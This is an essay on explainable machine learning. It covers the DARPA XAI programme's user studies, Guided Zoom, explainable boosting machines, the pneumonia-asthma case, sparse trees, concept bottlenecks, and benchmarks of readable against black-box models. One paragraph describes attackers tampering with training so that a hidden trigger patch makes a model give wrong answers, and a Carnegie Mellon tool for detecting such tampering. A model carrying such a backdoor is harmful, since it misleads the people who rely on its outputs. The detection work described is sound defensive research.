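*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) reports one of the programme's more detailed experiments. The team, at Oregon State University, built a simple strategy game in which a program controls a tank surrounded by four areas and must attack something in one of them each turn. It gains points for damaging or destroying enemies and loses points when it or its friends take damage. The program had trained on 30,000 games, learning to estimate how many points each possible attack would eventually bring.

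Normally, such a program produces a single number for each attack, which shows what it prefers but not why. The researchers instead trained a separate network for each of six kinds of reward, such as damage to an enemy fort or the destruction of a town. The value of an attack is the sum of the six estimates:

value of an attack = estimate for reward 1 + estimate for reward 2 + … + estimate for reward 6

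The game displayed these estimates as bars. If one attack has +150 for damage to enemies and −100 for damage to friends, while another has +60 and −20, the program chooses the first, because its total is 50 and the other's is 40. The bars show that the greater damage to enemies outweighed the greater damage to friends. They explain the choice with perfect fidelity, because the program chooses by adding up these numbers, but they do not show how each network arrived at its estimate.

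The other kind of explanation was a saliency map, a picture in which brighter areas mattered more to the program. To make the maps, the researchers changed one property at a time, for instance by turning a friend into an enemy or altering an object's health by 30%, and measured the effect on the estimates.

The 124 participants were students who had never taken an AI course and were not studying computer science. One group saw reward bars, one saw saliency maps, one saw both and one saw neither. At each of 14 turns, participants predicted the tank's next attack before seeing what it did and any explanation their group received. At the end they described in writing how the program made its decisions, and the researchers scored these descriptions against a list of points.

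Participants who saw both kinds of explanation wrote significantly better descriptions than those who saw neither (p = 0.005, meaning that if explanations made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance about once in 200 experiments). Neither kind by itself produced a significant improvement over no explanation. The reward bars also exposed a flaw that was almost invisible in the tank's behaviour. During training, the program had sometimes attacked at random and hit friendly targets, and it continued to predict penalties for this long after it had stopped doing it. The eight participants who noticed the flaw had all seen the reward bars.

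No group's predictions improved over the session. At some turns every group did worse than random guessing (25%), because the tank's choice went against most people's intuition. At four others, at least three quarters of the participants without explanations predicted correctly, so explanations could add little. At three turns the group with both explanations did worst and the group with none did best. Participants with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. Some of them tried to consider everything they had seen, while people without explanations successfully used simple rules such as "it attacks the weakest enemy".

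The experiment therefore supports Turek's findings about task difficulty and mental effort, but it is weaker evidence that explanations gave people a usable understanding. One of the main things participants' descriptions were scored on was whether they mentioned that the program tries to maximise its score, and 36 of the 46 participants who mentioned this had seen bars showing predicted scores. Some of the improvement in the descriptions may show only that people remembered what was on the screen.

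The Oregon team concluded that no explanation was best for every person and situation, and changed its approach. Dodge, Anderson and colleagues recount in *From "No Clear Winner" to an Effective XAI Process* that the team suspected people struggled to form a coherent picture of the tank program because the program had no model of its own world. The team built a new program, for a game based on StarCraft II, that plans by looking ahead through a tree of possible moves. Eleven participants who could explore the tree made 48 comments that drew on the explanations, compared with 20 from another eleven who saw only one step ahead.

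The clearest improvement came from changing what people did with the explanations. The team adapted the after-action review, a procedure the US Army devised in the 1970s. Participants first predicted what should happen, then watched the game, described what had happened, explained why and suggested changes. They reported an average of 13.2 problems with the program's reasoning, against 6.3 in a comparison group that used the same explanations without the procedure. They also found more of the ten known flaws, and a larger share of the problems they reported were real.

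Both groups in this experiment had the same program and explanations, so the difference in understanding came entirely from the procedure. A graph that assigns each type of model a fixed amount of explainability cannot show that result.

### Guided Zoom and the claim that explanation improves accuracy

Turek also presented evidence that explainable AI can make models more accurate, which would be the reverse of the trade-off. His main example was Guided Zoom, a method for telling apart very similar things, such as species of bird. In *Guided Zoom*, Bargal, Zunino and colleagues (2018) started by observing that when a network's first guess is wrong, its second or third is often right. On a collection of dog photographs, the network's first guess was right 86.9% of the time, but the correct breed was among its first five guesses 98.9% of the time.

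Guided Zoom takes the network's top few predictions and uses an explanation method to find the part of the photograph that most supports each one. It cuts out that part and passes it to a second network, trained on similar cut-outs from photographs that the first network classified correctly. Guided Zoom then blacks out the part and finds the next most important one, repeating this step once more to give three cut-outs per prediction. The final score for each prediction weights the first network's probability at 0.4 and the second network's probabilities for the three cut-outs at 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

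Suppose the first network gives a probability of 0.5 that the bird is a yellow-throated vireo and 0.4 that it is a yellow-breasted chat. If the second network gives each vireo cut-out 0.3 and each chat cut-out 0.6, the vireo scores 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.38 and the chat scores 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52, so the answer changes from the vireo to the chat.

The researchers applied the method to ResNet-101, a standard image network, and to MA-CNN, a more specialised network that already examines several parts of an image. The table shows the percentage of test images that each network classified correctly. The ResNet-101 figures are Turek's; the paper's figures with Guided Zoom are 0.1 points higher for dogs and 0.2 points higher for aircraft.

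| Images | ResNet-101 | ResNet-101 with Guided Zoom | MA-CNN | MA-CNN with Guided Zoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 82.3 | 85.0 | 86.5 | 87.6 |
| Dogs | 86.9 | 88.3 | – | – |
| Aircraft | 87.5 | 88.9 | 89.9 | 90.7 |

Guided Zoom removed about 15% of ResNet-101's errors on birds and 11% on dogs and aircraft. The cause of these gains is uncertain, because the method adds a second complete ResNet-101 and gives it close-up views, and either change might help without any explanation. AlexNet, for example, had gained from averaging alone. The paper reports no test in which the second network received cut-outs from random parts of each photograph, which could have shown how much the explanation method contributed. MA-CNN without Guided Zoom also did better than ResNet-101 with it on birds and aircraft.

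A similar test undermined a related claim about systems that answer questions about pictures. Two training methods, HINT and SCR, had improved such systems by encouraging them to rely on the parts of an image that people considered relevant. *Visual Grounding Methods for VQA are Working for the Wrong Reasons!* (2020) reports that accuracy still improved when random parts were used instead, even if they changed on every pass through the training data. Guided Zoom works differently and might pass such a test, but its results cannot rule out the same problem.

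Even if the explanation method produced the entire gain in accuracy, Guided Zoom does not show that making a model easier to understand can make it more accurate. The explanations go straight from one network to another, and no person reads them. The combined system also has two large networks where the original had one, so someone who wanted to know why it chose the chat would have more computation to trace.

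Turek gave another example in which people did use the explanations. Attackers can tamper with training so that a hidden trigger, such as a small coloured patch, makes a model give wrong answers. Carnegie Mellon University built a tool that helps people work out what the trigger might look like and test their guesses. In September 2020, people using the tool detected tampered models better than the automatic systems then available. This is better evidence that explanations can be useful, although the tool improved the detection of faulty models and not the models' accuracy.

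### The missing scale

DARPA asked the psychology team for a computational model of explanation, a program that would predict how effective a given explanation would be. Its predictions could have given the graph's horizontal axis a scale. The team was to deliver the model after two years, then check its predictions against the user studies each year. In the schedule that Gunning and Aha published in 2019, the team was developing a "theoretical model" instead. The article includes an early version, a diagram in which an explanation changes the user's mental model, which in turn affects performance and trust. This version helped the evaluators decide what to measure, but it could not predict how effective an explanation would be.

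Turek does not report how the eleven teams' systems compared in accuracy with systems that could not produce explanations, although the control condition could have supplied these measurements for the vertical axis of the 2016 graph. His slides show that graph again, then a version with the programme's new techniques added. He labelled both versions "notional".

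## Models designed to be readable

In DARPA's graph, the decision tree represents readable models, but there are several other kinds. Each stays readable by excluding certain patterns, so the accuracy it loses depends on whether those patterns matter in the data.

### Additive models and explainable boosting machines

An additive model replaces the straight-line effects of logistic regression with curves whose shapes come from the data, and it can include terms for a few pairs of inputs:

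g(E[y]) = b₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

E[y] is the average outcome the model predicts, which for a yes/no question is the probability of "yes". The function g converts it to a scale on which effects add up. For probabilities, this scale is usually the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), called z in the credit model. Each fᵢ is the curve for one input, and each fᵢⱼ is the term for a pair of inputs. A person can view the curves as graphs and the pair terms as heat maps, and can check a single prediction by reading one value off each and adding them up.

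The explainable boosting machine is a common way of training such a model. *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) describes Microsoft's free software for it. Training starts with every curve flat. The program fits a very small decision tree to the model's remaining errors using only the first input, then adds a small fraction of the result to that input's curve. It recalculates the errors and does the same for each of the other inputs in turn, then returns to the first and repeats the cycle for thousands of rounds.

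Suppose a lender's model predicts the loss on each loan in euros and currently underestimates losses for borrowers under 25 by €100. A tree that splits at age 25 detects this error. If the program adds 4% of each correction, it raises the curve for those ages by €4 and leaves €96 for other inputs or later rounds. The small steps matter because inputs overlap. For example, young borrowers have often spent little time at their current address. If the program corrected the whole €100 at once, it would attribute the entire correction to whichever input came first.

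At the end, the program adds up all the trees that used age to get a single curve for age. Any number of trees can be combined into one graph this way if they all use the same single input, unlike the trees of a random forest, which mix inputs.

Caruana (2020), one of the Microsoft researchers behind the software, explains in a tutorial that the program fits the single curves first. It then freezes them, ranks the possible pairs of features by how well they match the remaining errors, and runs the same rotation on as many of the top pairs as the user wants. According to the documentation for InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*, the software has by default mixed the rotation with "greedy" steps since February 2024, which may change the curves. Two versions of the software can therefore draw different curves from the same data, which is a reason not to read much into small bumps.

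An additive model with pair terms cannot represent an effect that depends on three or more inputs together. On the ten-input parity task, it could do no better than always predicting one half. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) notes that the software can fit terms for three inputs but does not display them in its global explanations. The curves also need inputs that mean something by themselves, so the method suits tabular data, with columns such as age or income, but not the pixels of a photograph.

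### The pneumonia case

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the mid-1990s medical project behind the best-known argument for readable models. Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one set of patients, a network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

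The researchers also tried a program that learned if-then rules. It was less accurate than the networks, but people could read its rules. According to one rule, patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that relied on the rule to send asthmatics home would have denied them the care that lowered their risk.

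The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without asthmatic patients, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received unusually intensive care, and the networks could have made the same mistake about them. The researchers therefore chose to use logistic regression on patients. It had also made the mistake about asthma, but they could correct that by changing one weight.

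Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets with an additive model. The dataset described 14,199 patients with 46 inputs each, and about 11% of the patients had died. They trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. They also tried to predict which patients at a large hospital would return within 30 days of going home. The table gives the AUC for each model.

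| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model, single curves only | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pair terms | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The additive model with pair terms did best on pneumonia and practically tied with boosted trees on readmission. But the pneumonia scores are close together, and the comparison leaves out the old neural network, which had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the pneumonia data. The additive model beat logistic regression by 0.014, so it may not quite have matched the network.

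The pneumonia model had 56 terms, with one curve for each of the 46 inputs and ten terms for pairs of inputs. The asthma curve again showed asthma lowering the risk. A user can delete that term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Without the term, the model still underestimates the danger because it treats asthmatics like everyone else. Redrawing it requires a doctor's judgement, since the data contain little about asthmatics who did not get intensive care.

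The asthma pattern, like the leopard spots, also held in the test set, so testing could not have exposed it. A model that wrongly treats asthma as protective predicts asthmatics' deaths better than one a doctor has corrected, so making the model safer would probably lower its AUC.

Other curves also needed investigation. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, perhaps for the same reason as asthma. The heart-rate curve had an odd shape because 91% of patients had a recorded rate of zero and none had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Staff had apparently entered zero for normal rates.

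Doctors could easily recognise the asthma curve as wrong because they already knew that asthma is dangerous. Other features are harder to judge. The risk jumped at age 67, for example, and Caruana and colleagues could only suggest that retirement might have changed people's activity or health insurance. The curves show exactly how the model calculates risk, but they are based on correlations, and their shapes could change if someone added or removed an input.

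### Sparse trees and rule lists

Programs usually grow decision trees greedily. They choose the best first question, then the best question for each branch, and never go back. After a poor choice near the top, a tree may need many extra questions to make up for it. Hu, Rudin and Seltzer (2019), in *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, instead search for the tree that has the lowest value of

share of training cases the tree gets wrong + λ × number of leaves

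where λ is a penalty that the user chooses. The penalty favours small trees because people find trees with fewer leaves easier to understand, as user studies cited by Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, have found.

Suppose that λ is 0.01 and a tree with four leaves misclassifies 180 of 1,000 past borrowers. Its total is 0.18 + 0.04 = 0.22. One leaf holds 200 borrowers, of whom 140 repaid and 60 defaulted, so it predicts repayment and makes 60 mistakes. There are two questions that could split it:

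- "More than two missed payments?" separates 50 borrowers, of whom 35 defaulted, from 150, of whom 25 defaulted. The new leaves make 15 + 25 = 40 mistakes, so the total falls to 0.16 + 0.05 = 0.21 and the extra leaf is worth its penalty.
- "Less than a year at current address?" separates 40 borrowers, of whom 23 defaulted, from 160, of whom 37 defaulted. The new leaves make 17 + 37 = 54 mistakes, so the total rises to 0.174 + 0.05 = 0.224 and the extra leaf is not worth it.

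A split that gains too little by itself may still belong in the best tree if it makes a better split possible later. For example, when the outcome depends on whether exactly one of two inputs is "yes", splitting on the first input gains nothing, but then splitting on the second classifies every case correctly. An optimal method therefore has to consider whole trees. With 20 yes/no inputs, Hu and colleagues count 941 million trees that use at most three splits to classify any one case.

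The program avoids checking most trees by calculating a limit on how good an unfinished tree can become. Suppose the best total so far is 0.21, and an unfinished tree has seven leaves, with the ones it will keep already misclassifying 15% of all cases. Its total cannot fall below 0.15 + 0.07 = 0.22, so the program discards it and every tree that would grow from it. Babbar and colleagues cite earlier findings that greedy trees are on average one or two percentage points less accurate than optimal ones. Their method searches thoroughly near the top of the tree and greedily near the leaves, which makes it over 100 times faster than fully optimal methods with almost no loss of accuracy.

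Counting mistakes works badly when one outcome is rare. If 1% of borrowers default and λ is 0.01, no tree has a lower total than a single leaf that always predicts repayment. *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (Lin, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) extended the search to other measures, including a version of AUC.

A rule list is a chain of if-then rules that ends in a default, such as "if more than three missed payments, refuse; otherwise, if income is below €15,000 and the applicant moved within the last year, refuse; otherwise, accept". The first rule that fits a case decides it, so a reader must remember that each rule applies only to cases that no earlier rule fits. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues found the best list in a similar way, with a penalty for each rule instead of each leaf, and applied the method to predicting reoffending (*Learning Certifiably Optimal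 Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, 2017).

Trees and lists handle interactions well but are poor at adding up many small effects. For example, an additive model can represent the rule "refuse anyone with at least five of these ten warning signs" with only ten equal steps, one for each sign. A tree has to check signs until five are found present or six absent. This can happen in 462 ways, so the tree needs 462 leaves.

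### Concept bottleneck models

None of these models can work directly from the pixels of a photograph. In a concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), a neural network first predicts concepts that people have named, such as "yellow breast" or "hooked beak". A second model then identifies the bird's species from those concepts alone. Someone who notices that the network got the breast colour wrong can correct it, and the second model will recalculate the answer. This works reliably only if the second model gets no other information about the picture. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) points out that the benefit also depends on which concepts and cases people check.

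*Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) describes two ways of training. In independent training, the network learns to predict the concepts, while a second model learns to predict the final answer from the true concepts that people have recorded. In joint training, both are trained together to reduce errors in the concepts and in the final answer.

Joint training can cause leakage, in which a concept carries information that its name does not describe. This can happen because the concepts usually pass to the second model as probabilities rather than as yes or no. Suppose that two species both have red wings. The network could learn to give "red wings" a probability of 0.90 for one and 0.95 for the other, and the second model could tell them apart by checking whether the number exceeds 0.92. Someone who sees red wings and corrects the probability to 1 may then change the predicted species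 for no apparent reason. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) warns that leakage undermines both the meaning of the concepts and the effect of corrections.

Passing only yes or no prevents this trick, but the model's main restriction is then that it cannot distinguish two species that match on every listed concept. People also have to choose the concepts and, in the original design, label training images with them. Some later versions have a language model propose the concepts and a second system match them to images. The first stage is still a black box, so a user can see that the network detected a hooked beak but not how.

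### Prototype networks

A prototype network explains its answer by showing similar examples. In ProtoPNet, a neural network turns each region of a photograph into a list of numbers and compares it with stored lists, called prototypes, each taken from a region of a training image. For each prototype, the program keeps the similarity score of the best-matching region. The score for a bird species is a weighted sum of these similarity scores. If a photograph scores 0.9 against a stored vireo throat and 0.4 against a stored vireo wing, and both have a weight of 2, together they add 2.6 to the vireo's score. The user sees each matching region of the photograph beside the training image region it matched.

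Training adjusts the network and the prototypes so that images lie close to prototypes of their own class and far from those of other classes. Periodically, the program replaces each prototype with the nearest region from the training images, so that every prototype can be shown as a picture.

The user can see which regions matched, but not which features made them score as similar. She may assume that two throats match because both are yellow, when the network responded to their texture or the lighting. Each prototype contributes only its best match to the sum, so the sum cannot reflect how parts are arranged unless one region covers them all.

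### Sending the hard cases to a black box

A model can be readable for only some cases. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (Schwartz, Berton and van Erven, November 2026) describes trees in which each leaf answers yes, answers no, or passes the case to a black box.

The simplest of their methods grows an ordinary decision tree, then chooses for each leaf whether to use the tree's prediction or pass the cases to the black box, with a penalty for each case passed on. Suppose the penalty is 0.1 mistakes per case and a leaf holds 100 cases. If the tree is wrong for 30 of them and the black box is wrong for 12, passing them on counts as 12 + 10 = 22 mistakes. This is fewer than 30, so the method uses the black box. In another leaf of 100 cases, where the tree makes 15 mistakes and the black box 8, passing them on would count as 18, so the method uses the tree. Raising the penalty keeps more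 cases in the tree but usually makes the combined system less accurate.

Schwartz and colleagues also tried two methods that take the black box into account while growing the tree. Across 15 datasets, all the methods' results were within 0.6 percentage points of one another on average. With the best-performing trees, raising the minimum share of cases the tree must answer from a quarter to three quarters lowered accuracy by about two points.

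They then put such a tree on top of a concept bottleneck to classify photographs of 200 bird species using 112 concepts. The second stage of a concept bottleneck model is often itself a neural network, and the one they compared against had about 60,000 parameters. A tree that asked at most eight questions matched that network's accuracy while classifying 57% of cases and passing the rest to a network that works from pixels.

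When the tree answers a case, its path is the exact reason for the answer, given the concepts, and any other case that follows the same path gets the same answer. For the other 43% of cases, the user learns only why the tree passed the case on. Simple questions handle these cases badly, and according to Turek's summary of the DARPA studies, explanations were particularly valuable in unusual cases.

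### When a readable model is too big to read

Schwartz and colleagues call simple models interpretable only if they are "of reasonable size". Caruana's readmission model had 4,456 terms. At one minute per term, reading it would take 74 hours, compared with less than an hour for the pneumonia model.

Caruana and colleagues reply that a doctor needs to see only the terms that matter most for her patient, often fewer than 100. They show the top six for a patient whose predicted probability of returning to the hospital was 93%. Those six terms add 1.49 to the log odds. Getting from the average rate of 8.9% to 93% takes about 4.95, so the other 4,450 terms together contributed more than two thirds of the increase. Four of the six count the patient's hospital stays over overlapping periods (ever, and in the last twelve, six and three months), so the division of credit among them is somewhat arbitrary.

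Sorting the terms by importance helps the doctor more than it helps a reviewer looking for another mistake like the asthma rule, because such a mistake might affect only a small group of patients and rank low on the list. The reviewer still has an advantage over someone inspecting a neural network, because each term has a fixed meaning and she can divide the work among colleagues. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi et al., 2026) distinguishes models that a person can work through as a whole, such as small trees, from models that a person can understand part by part, such as additive ones. A model with thousands of terms is readable only part by part.

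Keeping a model small has drawbacks. Billa and colleagues found that methods explicitly designed to produce small models take much longer to train. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) proposes training a full explainable boosting machine and then letting an expert remove or add terms, even if this makes the model less accurate.

A short model can also be unreadable if people do not understand its inputs. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Explanations*, give the example of a loan refused because the applicant's "character" was too low. They asked people to rate how well they understood each input in two datasets, selected the ten inputs most useful for prediction, and kept the five that people understood best. The resulting models remained accurate, but the team has not yet tested whether users understand their explanations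 better.

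## How much accuracy readable models lose in practice

A lender that uses only readable models has fewer models to choose from, so it may lose some accuracy. The loss is the difference in accuracy between the best possible model of any kind and the best possible readable one. Benchmarks compare only the models that were tested, so a readable model can score highest even when a more accurate unreadable model is possible.

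### The cost of a readability constraint

Let F be a class of models and R the readable models within it. A model's error here is its average error over every case it might meet, not just those in one test set. Then

cost of readability = lowest error in R − lowest error in F

The best model in the readable class R cannot be more accurate than the best model in the larger class F, because every model in R also belongs to F. The loss in accuracy is small when a readable model belongs to F's Rashomon set, which contains all the models in F whose error is within a chosen margin of the lowest.

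This argument requires F to include the readable models. A random forest's predictions form a step function, which can only approximate a smooth curve. If the true risk follows a logistic regression exactly, the best logistic regression is therefore more accurate than any forest of limited size.

A lender never has the best model in either class. It has whatever training produces from a limited number of past borrowers, and the error of that model has three parts:

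error of the trained model = lowest error any model could have + approximation error + estimation error

Approximation error is the gap between the best possible model and the best model in the chosen class. Estimation error is the gap between that second model and the one that training found. Restricting the class may increase approximation error and cannot reduce it, but it often reduces estimation error because a restricted model has fewer ways to fit noise in the data.

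Suppose a perfect model would misclassify 10% of borrowers, the best neural network would match it, and the best additive model would misclassify 12% because it leaves out some interactions. With data on 1,000 past borrowers, estimation error adds one percentage point for the additive model, bringing it to 13%, and five for the network, bringing it to 15%. Both additions are inversely proportional to the square root of the number of past borrowers.

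| Past borrowers | Additive model, error (%) | Neural network, error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 + 1 = 13 | 10 + 5 = 15 |
| 4,000 | 12 + 0.5 = 12.5 | 10 + 2.5 = 12.5 |
| 100,000 | 12 + 0.1 = 12.1 | 10 + 0.5 = 10.5 |

Readability lowers the best achievable accuracy by two points in every row. Yet the trained additive model is two points more accurate than the black box with 1,000 borrowers and 1.6 points less accurate with 100,000. Benchmarks compare trained models, so a readable model may score higher only because the black box had too little data.

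### Accuracy against complexity

Readable models also vary in size. Suppose the lender has trees with four, five, six and nine leaves that misclassify 18%, 16%, 17% and 15% of borrowers, respectively. The lender has no reason to use the six-leaf tree, since the five-leaf tree is both smaller and more accurate. The five-leaf tree dominates the six-leaf one, which means it is at least as good on both accuracy and explainability and better on at least one. Joshi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) apply this term to trees that imitate a black box in *Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models*.

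The models that no other model dominates form the Pareto front, which here consists of the trees with four, five and nine leaves. A lender using one of these trees faces a trade-off, because it can gain accuracy only by accepting a larger tree. A lender using the six-leaf tree can switch to one that is both smaller and more accurate.

Billa and colleagues found that adding powers and products of the inputs to a linear regression made it more accurate but also much longer. They also found that optimal sparse trees were far smaller than greedily grown ones and only slightly less accurate. They compared complexity only within a family of models, because there is no agreed way to decide whether a tree with ten leaves is easier to read than a set of ten curves.

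### Benchmarks on tabular data

Researchers have long known that simple models can come close to complex ones on tabular data. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites the statistician David Hand's finding that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. That can still leave a noticeable gap. If guessing is wrong 40% of the time and a complex model is wrong 10% of the time, a simple model that achieves 90% of that improvement over guessing is wrong 13% of the time, so it makes 30% more errors than the complex model.

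In January 2026, Billa and colleagues published the largest recent comparison of readable models. They ran nine methods on 137 datasets that required predicting a quantity and seven methods on 79 datasets with a yes/no outcome, all from the public Penn Machine Learning Benchmark. For quantities, explainable boosting machines ranked first, but their scores were not significantly better than those of symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula. Plain linear models did much worse. For yes/no outcomes, explainable boosting machines had a slight lead, but the scores of most methods overlapped and no stable ranking emerged.

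The choice of readable model can therefore matter a good deal, and Breiman had tried only single trees. Billa's team tested no black boxes, so its results do not measure how much accuracy is lost by choosing a readable model instead. It also kept the models small, allowing explainable boosting machines at most two pair terms and ordinary trees at most six levels. Symbolic regression did well on small datasets but comparatively worse on large ones, where its formulas stayed short. Tripling its time limit on ten of the large datasets made almost no difference. This is an example of approximation error, since extra data cannot improve a formula that is too short to use them.

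In *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven commonly used models, including black boxes, on 20 tabular datasets. After 68,500 runs, they concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" on such data. This refutes the belief that only black boxes can be accurate, but additive models could still be slightly less accurate on average. The team also rated how interpretable the models were. Decision trees rated low, although DARPA's graph had put them at the top, and Billa and colleagues call the low rating counter-intuitive.

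A wider survey gives reason to distrust any single comparison. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) collected 143 papers that had tested both kinds of model on a total of 430 real datasets. The original researchers preferred the network on 27% of the datasets and the additive model on 19%, called them equal on 9%, and gave no clear verdict on the rest. When Doohan and colleagues analysed the scores themselves, they found no consistent winner.

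Differences between papers accounted for 76% to 97% of the variation in the accuracy gap between the two models that remained after adjusting for year, field, dataset size and network size. The exact share depended on the measure of accuracy. The result therefore depended heavily on who ran the comparison, perhaps because some teams tuned one of the models more carefully. Most of the networks were also small. Only about a third of the comparisons gave enough detail to count parameters, and the median among those was 21, not counting the input layer. These papers provide little evidence of what a large modern network would achieve.

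### Boosted trees and pretrained models

Boosted trees have usually been the most accurate alternative to readable models on tabular data. Like an explainable boosting machine, they add up many small trees that each correct the remaining errors, but each tree can combine inputs freely. *TabArena* (2025), a public benchmark, compares three popular boosted-tree programs with an explainable boosting machine and several neural networks. The table shows some of its results for tuned single models.

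| Model | Type | Elo | Improvability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable boosting machine | Additive | 1236 | 15.0 |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1450 | 9.0 |
| TabM | Neural network | 1455 | 7.7 |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 1475 | 7.8 |

Elo is the rating system used in chess. CatBoost's rating is 239 points higher than the additive model's, so it should beat that model on about four datasets in five. The ratings are uncertain by roughly 20 to 35 points. Improvability is how much lower the best method's error is than the model's, as a percentage averaged over the datasets. If the additive model has an AUC of 0.850 on a dataset (an error of 0.150) and the averages in the table apply, the best method would have an AUC of about 0.873 and CatBoost about 0.862. The additive model often loses to CatBoost, but typically by about one point of AUC.

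The order can change on smaller datasets. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) ranked six models for predicting a quantity on datasets with fewer than 2,000 rows and ten inputs. The explainable boosting machine had an average rank between 2.26 and 2.37, ahead of the boosted-tree program XGBoost at 3.30. TabArena's datasets are larger, with 500 to 100,000 training cases according to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), so the two results fit the pattern in the lending example.

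TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on artificial tables, came first in Jia's ranking, at 1.63. A lender gives it the records of past borrowers and a new applicant's details, and it predicts the applicant's outcome without further training. Such pretraining can reduce estimation error without restricting the class of models, so it could weaken the main advantage that readable models have when data are scarce.

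Pretrained models now lead the field. *TabAbax* (2026), a technical report from November, ranks 99 methods on TabArena's 51 datasets. Improvability is 13.0% for TabPFN-2.6, 7.6% for its successor TabPFN-3.5 and 4.4% for Kumo-Tabular. Adding a better model to the comparison raises the improvability of the others, so the additive model's 15.0% from 2025 probably understates how far it trails the best models today. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that TabPFN-3 had a higher average AUC than CatBoost on 13 of 14 loan-default datasets.

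Switching from one black box to another can change accuracy as much as switching from a readable model to a black box. Across 49 datasets, *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports an average score of 0.854 for TabPFN and 0.828 for XGBoost, a difference of 0.026 (95% interval 0.010 to 0.047). A bank that uses XGBoost may lose more accuracy by not switching to TabPFN than it would by switching to an additive model.

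Pretrained models can also make readable ones more accurate. The explainable boosting machine in Jia's ranking had four interaction terms that the team found by analysing TabPFN's predictions. Additive models were generally more accurate with terms chosen this way than with terms chosen by the software's usual method, so some of the accuracy they lose comes from picking the wrong interactions and can be recovered. However, the terms could involve three inputs, and such terms are harder to draw than a curve or a heat map.

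In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) changed the last step of a pretrained model so that each prediction is a weighted average of the outcomes of past cases. The modified model performed about as well as other pretrained models on 55 datasets. A loan officer using it could see which past borrowers counted most towards a decision, but not why the network treated them as similar to the applicant.

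### Images, sound and text

Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux write in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data?* that deep learning has made "tremendous progress" on text and images, but that its advantage on tables is unclear. This is largely because the inputs differ, and a single pixel is far less informative than a column such as income. An additive model of the pixels would add up thousands of nearly useless curves. More photographs would not help, because the problem is approximation error, which comes from the limits of the model's form. An additive model of the individual readings in a sound recording would have the same problem.

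Text is a partial exception, because single words carry meaning. A logistic regression on word counts can sort articles by topic, but it cannot distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog".

Most of the accuracy on such data seems to come from learned features, and relatively little from the final step that turns them into an answer. *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data* (2026) tests different final steps on embeddings, the lists of numbers that a pretrained network produces to represent an input such as an image or a passage of text. One of them, k-nearest neighbours, finds the most similar training examples and takes a vote, and Billa and colleagues count it as readable. With medium-length embeddings its average accuracy was 83.2%, compared with 83.1% for CatBoost and 85.4% for TabPFN. With short embeddings its accuracy was 78.9%. Moving from short to medium embeddings therefore added about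 four points, while replacing k-nearest neighbours with TabPFN, the best black-box final step, added about two.

A readable final step loses little accuracy here only because a black box has already learned the features. Without the black box, a designer would have to use handmade features, and the 2012 ImageNet contest gives an idea of how much accuracy that would lose. AlexNet beat the runner-up, which used handmade features, by almost 11 percentage points, and later networks did better still. The accuracy gap on images is thus many times larger than the typical gap on tables.

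### Testing the other axis

All these comparisons measure accuracy and rest on the assumption that additive models and small trees are easier to understand. Bell and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, tested that assumption in two areas of public policy. To measure understanding, they gave people tasks with right answers, such as predicting a model's output or identifying its most important input, and also asked them how well they thought they understood the model.

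People could understand the black boxes about as well as the interpretable models, and the team found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability. They suggested this was because interpretable models have their own weaknesses as explanations, and because extra information about a model can confuse people and make them do worse on the tasks. In DARPA's tank experiment, participants with the most explanation also sometimes predicted worst.

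This is evidence against ranking models by type, as DARPA's graph does, but it doesn't show that the two kinds are equally easy to understand. A study can miss a difference because it is too small or its tasks are too insensitive. People can also predict many outputs from common sense alone. And the tasks don't test whether people can find a model's flaws, which is what made readability valuable in the pneumonia project. Someone could name that model's most important input and predict its output for most patients without discovering that it treated asthma as protective. Finding that flaw took an expert with time to inspect the whole model.

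### When one or two points matter

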